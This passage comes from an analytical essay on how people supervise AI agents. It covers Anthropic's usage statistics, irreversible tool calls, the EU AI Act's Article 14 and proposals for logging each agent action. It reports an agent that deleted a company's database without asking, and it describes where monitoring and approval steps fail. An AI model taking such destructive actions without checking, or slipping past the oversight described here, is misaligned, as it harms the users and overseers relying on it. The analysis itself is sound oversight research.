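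Anthropic reported the two rates separately, so it is unclear whether the interruptions came in the auto-approved sessions. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared had averaged about five a day. Such unusually heavy users may have supervised Claude differently from the start. Anthropic also noted that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that some of the increase in auto-approve may reflect people changing a default they never liked.

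Most of the reasons Anthropic listed for interruptions had little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17%, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. Some users had received enough help (7%) or wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the code (7%). A correction can prevent an accident, but the interruption rate mostly measures how often people steer Claude.

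Claude also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than users interrupt it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic considers such stops an important kind of oversight but concedes that Claude may not stop at the right moments. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database should have stopped to ask but guessed instead.

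The longer Claude works without stopping, the harder it is to watch closely. A user can watch all of a typical 45-second turn, though Claude may make several tool calls before the user has understood the first. Far fewer people will closely watch the longest 0.1% of turns, which lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026. Anthropic found that these turns had lengthened steadily across model releases, which suggests that the cause was not only better models but also users giving existing models more freedom. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was growing rapidly.

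People may intervene less in an agent's work because there is less to correct, rather than because they are neglecting it. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Human involvement in API traffic

The API data cover a much wider range of agents, but Anthropic can see much less of how people supervise them. It estimated that 73% of the sampled tool calls had a human in the loop and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

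Human involvement was less common in harder work. Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls for tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls for highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. Anthropic suggested that this is because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence.

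Anthropic treats these estimates as an upper bound because Claude's mistakes were mostly finding human involvement where there was none. When the researchers checked its classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right if it had found no involvement. Many transcripts contain text written by a person who is not steering the agent. In the overnight mail system, for example, every transcript would include a customer's message, and a classifier could mistake the customer for a supervisor even though the customer can't stop the reply.

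The upper bound applies only to involvement Claude could infer from the transcript. Anthropic cannot see later review inside a company, so the true level could be higher. The 73% figure is therefore too uncertain to show that people supervise about three-quarters of agents' actions. It also covers very different kinds of involvement, because a person who approves every call and one who answers an occasional question could both count as being in the loop.

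### How companies supervise the agents they deploy

People who build agents can describe reviews that a model provider cannot see. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main survey results cover 86 systems already in use, including pilots. Of the 60 respondents who reported how long their agents run, 68% said at most about ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five.

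Pan and colleagues also found that 74% of systems relied on human evaluation, in which experts, operators or users check whether the output is correct. Only 31 respondents answered this question, and the checking can take place during development as well as in everyday use. The similarity to Anthropic's 73% is a coincidence, because Anthropic's figure is the share of tool calls in which a person seemed to be involved.

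The interviews give more detail about supervision. One team's agent recommends fixes for technical problems, and engineers carry them out. Another team's agent can read live systems but can only write bug reports for engineers to review. Agents that deal with people outside the company often have to follow a fixed sequence of actions and get human approval at critical steps. Some teams use a second model to score the agent's answers, then have an expert review the doubtful ones and a random sample of the rest.

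When engineers carry out the agent's recommendations themselves, its mistakes cannot directly affect the live system. Reviewing a random sample is closer to inspection, and may reveal a recurring fault without preventing its first effects. Sixteen of the 20 teams used workflows whose steps the developers had largely set in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict checks before anything reached the live system.

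A limit on the number of steps may not stop a system before it makes a mistake. The overnight mail system can answer a customer in three calls, so it could wrongly promise a refund well before reaching a ten-step limit. A person can prevent the mistake only if the system stops before the call that sends the reply.

Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks and cautioned against treating the results as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Their survey closed in October 2025. Johnston and colleagues found that requests for work that would take a person eight hours or more became much more common among Codex users over the following months, and frequent stops are harder to keep up in jobs that long.

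### Whether being able to intervene is enough

Anthropic considers oversight effective when a person is in a position to intervene, so it recommends that developers give users a trustworthy view of what an agent is doing and a simple way to redirect it. It also advises policymakers against requiring approval for every action, which would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

Requiring approval for every action can weaken the review of the few that need it. A user who has approved 200 requests to read files will probably approve the next request too, even if it is to delete one. The Claude Code data also suggest that many experienced users would turn off approval requests like these if they could.

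But monitoring can stop a harmful command only if the user has time to read it, recognise the danger and interrupt the agent before the command takes effect. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. Monitoring is much more useful when harm accumulates gradually. If an agent starts rewriting 300 files incorrectly, someone who notices after the fifth can stop it before it changes the other 295.

A person is in a position to intervene in an immediate, irreversible action only if the action requires approval or is delayed. This is compatible with Anthropic's principle, although the term "monitoring" can obscure it. A company could let its mail system read messages and draft replies freely but require approval before it sends anything that mentions a refund. If 0.8% of an agent's calls were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, a person who approved only those would see one request for every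 125 calls and could give each far more attention than if they had to approve every call.

It is hard to choose which calls a person should review. A rule can easily catch a command that sends an email, but it may miss a deletion that seems harmless only because someone assumes there is a backup. If the agent chooses when to ask for review, it may not ask because it has misunderstood the situation.

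Software may also be unusually easy to monitor. Anthropic pointed out that people can test code, compare versions and review changes before release. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may require as much expertise as doing it. A lawyer who watches an agent write a contract may still need hours to work out whether a clause protects the client.

### Too much to read, and agents left waiting

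The October 2026 study of Anthropic's staff by Wilmers and colleagues illustrates how scarce attention can become. It put the reading load of non-technical employees at about half their work week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists the study's estimates by department. Reading everything would take 12 hours a week in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, more than the 168 hours in a week.

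The estimates assume a reading speed of 250 words per minute, so 424 hours is about 6.4 million words. Checking a contract or a piece of code would take much longer than that. But people do not need to read everything an agent writes, since some of it is intermediate work and automated tests can check some of the code. The figures show that engineers cannot read all of their agents' output, but they may still review the actions that matter most.

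The same study found that agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for human input, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*. Agents produce more than people can read despite being idle most of the time, because they work quickly and one person can have many sessions open at once.

Suppose an employee has ten sessions open for five hours each during an eight-hour day. In each session, Claude works for one hour and waits for four, so it spends 80% of the time waiting. The employee still receives the output of ten hours of agent work. If the output of each hour takes 24 minutes to read, reading everything would take four hours, half the working day. Meanwhile, several agents may be waiting because the employee is reading another agent's output or is in a meeting.

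An agent waiting for input cannot do damage, so the 80% is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show that people review the work carefully before they answer. Someone with nine other agents waiting has a strong incentive to type "go ahead". By August, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six times as many hours as the employees directing them, according to BusinessToday's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Even an employee who did nothing but supervise could spend only ten minutes on each hour of agent work.

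The waiting time is also weak evidence about agents that run without an employee directing them. The staff study counted autonomous agents separately from interactive ones in at least some of its figures, and an autonomous agent presumably spends much less time waiting for answers. A company can therefore have dozens of idle interactive agents while autonomous ones work overnight with nobody monitoring them.

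Employees have responded by spending more time managing their agents. The share of interactive sessions for setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Hochstein mentions using an agent to sort other agents' requests and having one agent review another's output. These practices could help people find the important decisions, but they also make human review depend on another model's judgment about what is important.

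Agents' requests need to be sorted by how serious they are. One engineer in the study compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. If a request to delete a database looks just like a request to choose a file name, a busy person may approve both equally quickly.

Reliable agents can make this worse. Inc. Russia cites a Drexel University professor of management information systems who warned that when AI works reliably for months, employees learn that checking rarely changes the result. This is the automation bias that affected the radiologists and physicians, but here the system's good record creates it. Anthropic's staff use agents far more heavily than people at most companies, so their reading load is better evidence of where intensive use can lead than of current conditions elsewhere.

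### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems without requiring approval of every action. Under Article 14, providers must design systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

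As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, monitor it for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure. The article also requires providers to enable them to remain aware of automation bias. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, an observer has only logs and an off-switch, so a high-risk system that offered nothing more would probably not meet these requirements.

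The article does require approval beforehand in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The stricter rule makes sense because a false match could lead to the arrest of the wrong person, and stopping the system afterwards would do little to help.

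These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force a few days earlier, postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

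Companies that use high-risk systems will also have to ensure that the people overseeing them have the necessary competence, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Without this requirement, an employee who does not understand a credit score could count as a human in the loop even though they might not recognise a mistake.

Article 14 will not cover many agents even after it applies. Answering customers' questions about their orders and editing a car rental company's software are not normally high-risk uses under the Act. The same model could be covered in a product that ranks job applicants, whether a recruiter submits all the applications in one request or discusses them with the model one by one.

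## What a directive share can say about unattended consequential action

Suppose a researcher picks one session at random. Let D mean that the session is directive, and U that it contains at least one unattended consequential action. The probability of U is a weighted average of the rates among directive sessions and all others:

P(U) = P(U|D) × P(D) + P(U|not D) × P(not D)

P(U|D) is the share of directive sessions that contain an unattended consequential action, and P(U|not D) is the share among all other sessions. Anthropic's published shares give P(D), and therefore P(not D), but not P(U|D) or P(U|not D), which depend on what the agents did and whether anyone could have stopped them.

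### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 sessions, 400 are directive. Eight of the directive sessions (2%) and two of the other 600 (0.33%) contain an unattended consequential action.

| Scenario | Directive sessions with U | Other sessions with U | Total per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of sessions are directive | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| The directive share rises to 50% and both rates stay the same | 10 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
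| The directive share stays at 40% and the rate among directive sessions doubles | 16 | 2 | 18 |

A ten-point rise in the directive share adds fewer than two sessions with U. Doubling the rate adds eight without changing the directive share. The rate could double if, for example, users kept making the same requests but gave their agents access to payment systems.

Now suppose that four of the directive sessions and six of the others contain U. Both rates are 1%, so the total stays at ten whatever the directive share is, and the label carries no information about unattended action. If instead two directive sessions and eight others contained U, raising the directive share to 50% would lower the total to about 9.2.

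The same arithmetic limits how much P(U) could have changed as the directive share on Claude.ai rose from 27% to 39%. If the rates stayed the same, P(U) would have grown by 44% if every session with U were directive, because 39 is 1.44 times 27, and fallen by 16% if none were. Without the rates, the published shares are compatible with any change between those two figures.

Holding the rates fixed also assumes that sessions that change labels take on the risk of their new group, which may not be true. Anthropic's *Economic Index* suggested in September 2025 that users might be achieving more of their goals in a single exchange. Someone who once needed three follow-ups to get a working spreadsheet formula may now need none. The label changes from task iteration to directive, but the user does the same thing with the formula. If 100 sessions in the first example changed labels like this, the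 total would stay at ten and the rate among directive sessions would fall from 2% to about 1.7%.

There is some reason to expect a higher rate of U among directive sessions. In March 2026, Anthropic described API workflows as far more likely to be directive, "with less need for a human in the loop". But the difference between chat and the API could explain a higher rate even if the directive label adds no information. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 300 of 1,000 chat sessions are directive, and none of the 1,000 contains U because the chat only returns text. Of another 1,000 sessions through the API, 600 are directive. If 1% of API sessions contain U regardless of label, that makes six directive sessions and four others.

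Within either product, the directive label doesn't help predict whether a session includes unattended consequential action. But when a researcher pools the two products, such action occurs in 6 of 900 directive sessions (0.67%) and 4 of 1,100 others (0.36%), so directive sessions look almost twice as risky. More directive use in the chat window would add no unattended actions.

A few confirmed cases of unattended consequential action could help show whether the directive label is related to it. If 40% of sessions were directive and the label were unrelated to such action, the chance that at least eight of ten independent cases were directive would be only about 1%. We could therefore learn more about the label from ten cases with known labels than from another million labeled conversations with unknown consequences. The cases would have to be a fair sample, though, and the accidents that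 reach the news are probably the most dramatic ones.

### Four cases compared

The table applies the three-part test to four kinds of session. The labels are the ones a classifier would probably choose.

| Case | Likely label | Does the AI system produce the effect? | Does it matter, and is it hard to undo? | Was nobody able to stop it in time? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user reads a translation before using it | Directive | No | Depends on the text | No, the user can | Not U |
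| A company's software sends an API reply to a customer unread | Directive | Yes, together with the company's software | Yes if it promises a refund, no if it gives opening hours | Yes | U if the message matters |
| In a long interactive session, an agent deletes the only copy of some data without asking | Task iteration or feedback loop | Yes | Yes, if anyone needs the data | Yes, if the deletion takes effect at once | U |
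| A scheduled agent makes payments with no approval step | Directive or none | Yes | Usually, because the recipient may not return the money | Yes | Usually U |

The translation and the unread reply can have the same label even though only one of them meets the test. The deletion meets the test even though the user spent hours working with the agent. The label for the scheduled payments is uncertain because a timer may have started the session and the classifier has little human behaviour to assess.

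If an employee had to approve each payment and had time to check it, the payment agent would fail the third condition, but its label could stay the same.

A company could use the directive label as an alarm and investigate every directive session. In the first invented example, it would find eight of the ten sessions with U, but it would also have to investigate 392 without U. It would miss the other two, in which users worked more closely with the agent and might be the most surprised by an accident. An alarm that went off whenever an agent deleted data or sent money without approval would produce far fewer false alarms, but the company would need information about the agent's actions.

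### What the tool-call data allow

In its February 2026 agent study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible and that at most 73% had a human in the loop, so at least 27% had none, as far as the transcripts show.

These figures limit how many calls were both irreversible and without a human. At most 0.8% of calls were both, or about 8,000 of the 998,481 in the sample, because only 0.8% were irreversible. The share could also be zero, because the 27% of calls without a human could all have been reversible.

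A single estimate of the overlap requires assuming independence, meaning that irreversible calls are as likely as other calls to lack a human. If that were true and exactly 27% of calls lacked a human, the overlap would be 0.27 × 0.8%, or about 0.22% (some 2,160 calls). The independence assumption is doubtful here.

The overlap might be below 0.22% because developers require approval for the calls they consider irreversible, or above it because they connect agents to mail systems so that no employee has to approve each reply.

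Humans were also involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. If irreversible calls resembled those on the simplest tasks, 13% of them, or about 1,040, would lack a human. If they resembled those on the most complex tasks, 33%, or about 2,640, would. The actual number could be lower or higher than both estimates, since irreversible calls may resemble neither group.

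The upper limit depends only on the number of irreversible calls, so labeling errors can move it in either direction. If 5,000 of the roughly 8,000 calls that Claude flagged as irreversible were false alarms and it missed none, the limit would drop to about 0.3%. If there were no false alarms but Claude missed as many irreversible calls as it flagged, the limit would double to 1.6%.

Errors about human involvement change the estimate but not the upper limit. If 40% of calls actually lacked a human, the estimate would be 0.32%, assuming independence. The transcripts don't include reviews that companies carry out after receiving Claude's output, and counting those reviews would lower the estimate.

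The two kinds of error may also occur together. Claude could mistake a customer's message for a supervisor's, and the email that answers the customer is irreversible by Anthropic's standard. Claude may therefore overestimate human involvement most often in the calls that matter here, in which case even a direct count of calls with both labels would be too low.

Claude rated the same sample for reversibility and human involvement, so Anthropic could count the overlap directly. That count would still be better than limits calculated from two separate totals.

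But the overlap only approximates unattended consequential action. It can include irreversible actions that are trivial, and it can miss repairable actions that do serious harm or calls that a person in the loop has no time to stop. The 0.8% is therefore an upper limit only for irreversible calls without a human, not for everything that meets the three-part test.

The directive label does not narrow the range. Appel and colleagues found that 64% of API records were directive in November 2025. If the same share applied to the tool calls in Anthropic's later sample, the irreversible calls could all be among the directive ones, making up 1.25% of that group, or all among the others, making up 2.2% of that group. Readers cannot tell from the published totals which group is riskier.

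### Directive use as an early sign

The directive share might still be useful as an early sign of change. It takes little work to produce, because a model can label a conversation with one short prompt and nobody has to ask customers what their software does with the reply. Anthropic has used the same five patterns since its first Economic Index report. The earlier reports each relied on samples from a single week, but by June 2026 Anthropic was sampling conversations every day, so it could track the share much more closely.

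The argument also depends on how people get used to delegating. Someone who regularly accepts complete email drafts from a chatbot may become comfortable letting an agent send them. A company that has seen thousands of good replies may remove the employee who approves them. If people usually get used to delegating before they give an AI system permission to act unattended, the directive share could rise months before unattended action does.

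The survey in Anthropic's June report gives this idea some support. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to a sample of their sessions. People with a higher share of automated sessions thought AI could do more of their work, both now and in a year. Anthropic suggested that people who hand over whole tasks see what AI can complete, or that people who already believe in its abilities delegate more readily. Either could make someone more willing to give an agent more access.

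However, the answers and the sessions date from roughly the same few months, so they can't show whether delegation came first. The sessions also include Claude Code, where an agent may already have permission to edit files and run programs, so for some respondents the supposed early sign may partly measure the permissions it is meant to predict.

Comparisons by experience give less support for a link between directive use and unattended action. Long-standing users of Claude.ai were less directive than newer ones, while experienced users of Claude Code were more likely to turn on auto-approve. If one habit led to the other, both would probably rise with experience, although the two comparisons cover different groups of people.

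In late 2025, the automation share in chat fell while the longest Claude Code turns became longer. This appears at first to contradict the early-sign argument. The table compares the two sets of data.

| | Labels on Claude.ai | Longest turns in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Period | August to 13–20 November 2025 | Late September 2025 to early January 2026 |
| Population | Consumer accounts, including Free, Pro and Max in November | All interactive use of Claude Code |
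| Measure | Share of all sampled conversations | Length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds |
| Change | Automation fell from 49% to 45%, directive use from 39% to 32% | Rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 |

The periods overlap by only about seven weeks, and the chat data have no sample between August and mid-November. The whole fall in automation could have happened before the longest turns began to grow. In the next chat sample, from 5 to 12 February 2026, augmentation had risen slightly further. By then the longest Claude Code turns had shortened somewhat, so automation and turn length were no longer moving in opposite directions.

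A change in the chat share reflects many ordinary conversations, while one turn in 1,000 may come from a small group of unusually ambitious programmers. A long turn is also not necessarily consequential.

The chat samples are weak evidence that directive use is an early sign of changes in the longest turns. Directive use was high in August and had fallen by November. The longest turns grew from the autumn and shortened from mid-January. A delay of about two months fits this sequence quite well, but with only a few samples it is easy to find a delay that fits. Anthropic also gave other likely reasons for the shorter turns. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have replaced hobby projects with narrower work tasks.

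The directive share could also change because work moves from one product to another, even if nobody changes their habits. Anthropic reported that between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks rose by 14% in the API and fell by 18% on Claude.ai. It described coding as moving from collaborative use in chat to more automated use through the API. If the work that left Claude.ai was mostly collaborative, the directive share of the remaining chats would have risen, so this shift doesn't explain the fall in late 2025.

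A better test would follow the same users over time and check whether those whose chats become more directive are later more likely to turn on auto-approve or connect an agent to their email. Anthropic already linked individual respondents' sessions across Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code for its survey, so such a test seems feasible.

On the evidence so far, a sharp rise in directive use is a good reason to check whether people are also giving agents more permissions, but a fall offers little reassurance. In November 2025, the chat figures showed less automation while some programmers were letting agents work for much longer without interruption.

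### A record for each action

A better record would combine five pieces of information about each action. The table shows what it might contain for one reply from the overnight mail system.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | What the agent used and what it did | Sent an email promising a customer a refund of $400 |
| Permission | What the agent could do without asking, and who allowed it | Could send any reply, under a setting chosen by the support manager |
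| Reversibility | Whether someone could undo the effect, and how | Nobody can recall the email, but an employee can send a correction |
| Reviewer | Who checked the action, and whether it was a person or software | The support manager |
| Time of review | When the check took place, compared with the effect | 8:30 the next morning, six hours after the email went out |

The tool field helps establish whether the AI system produced the effect. It should include details such as the amount of money involved, because reversibility alone does not show how much an action matters. The other three fields help establish whether anyone could have stopped it. Without the time of review, a reader could mistake the manager for an effective safeguard, even though the customer received the promise hours before the manager reviewed it.

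If the record also included the conversation's label, a company could count how often unattended consequential actions occurred in directive sessions and in others, which would give the two rates missing from the equation.

Researchers have proposed several parts of such a record. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) assessed three ways to find out where, why and how people use agents. One is an identifier that an agent attaches to its outputs, such as a short label on a request to a bank's software. The identifier could link to an "agent card" listing the agent's tools, permissions and goals, along with the people and companies responsible for it.

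Another is an activity log of the agent's inputs and outputs. The company that runs the agent can record the whole session. A tool provider sees only the requests that reach its own service, but it may know much more about their effects. For example, a model developer might see that an agent sent a deletion command, while the cloud provider can check whether the data still exist. A reliable entry for reversibility may therefore need information from both.

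The third is real-time monitoring, in which software checks actions as they happen. Chan and colleagues suggested that a company could pause an unusually significant action until the user approves it, as banks do with suspicious payments. This could prevent harm that a log would only record. Monitoring works best for clear violations, such as exceeding a spending limit, because the software has to detect the problem immediately.

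These measures cover tools and permissions better than human review. An agent's log may show that someone clicked "approve", but it would miss a review done in another program. To fill in the last two fields, a company would have to connect the agent's log to its own approval records. Even then, the record could show how long a manager had a request open, but not whether they understood it.

Logs are also useful only if someone can find the important entries. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to log their activities automatically, which arguably makes some of their actions easier to follow than a human employee's. But agents work too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's employees had responded to the volume of agent output partly by building tools to make it more visible. With the five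 fields, such a tool could list every irreversible action that nobody reviewed beforehand, so an employee would not have to read the rest.

An alternative is to examine the software that controls an agent. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues scored this code for the agent's potential impact and the oversight it receives, and tried the method on applications built with AutoGen, a framework for creating agents. An inspector could use the method to check whether a program requires approval before making a payment, without reading customer data. But the code doesn't show how often the agent makes payments or how carefully employees check them.

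Detailed logs from an agent that handles someone's email, shopping and medical appointments would record much of that person's life. Chan and colleagues warned that governments or the companies running agents could use such logs for surveillance. If an agent can access files containing personal information, its logs may also count as personal data under the GDPR.

Many business customers don't want providers to keep any of their data. Chan and colleagues noted that some cloud providers offered language models without logging, although Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. That might be long enough to investigate a deleted database, but not a hiring agent whose bias becomes apparent only after a year. Real-time monitoring avoids some of the conflict between privacy and oversight because it doesn't require anyone to store the data, but it leaves less evidence for investigators.

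A company could protect privacy by recording less. The five fields do not require the full text of an email, and the company could keep detailed records only for actions above a certain level of risk. But the system would have to identify those actions correctly at the time. An agent that wrongly assumed a backup existed would treat a permanent deletion as low risk and record little about it, even though such deletions most need a detailed record.

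Chan and colleagues proposed giving investigators only the access they need, whether that is summary statistics, records without names or records that identify a user. Summary statistics are the safest, but they can hide rare and dangerous uses, as they may have in Anthropic's agent study.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support common standards for identifying agents and work with developers to understand their behaviour. It notes that researchers have protected privacy by giving agents test tasks, and that technical solutions may make monitoring in real use possible. Test tasks can show what an agent tends to do, but not which permissions a company has given it or whether employees review its work.

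Even a common standard would miss some agents. People can download a model and run it on their own computers, and then there may be no company able to keep a log. Chan and colleagues considered asking providers of computing power to help oversee large deployments of this kind, but a small one could still move money or delete records without leaving a trace outside its owner's machine.
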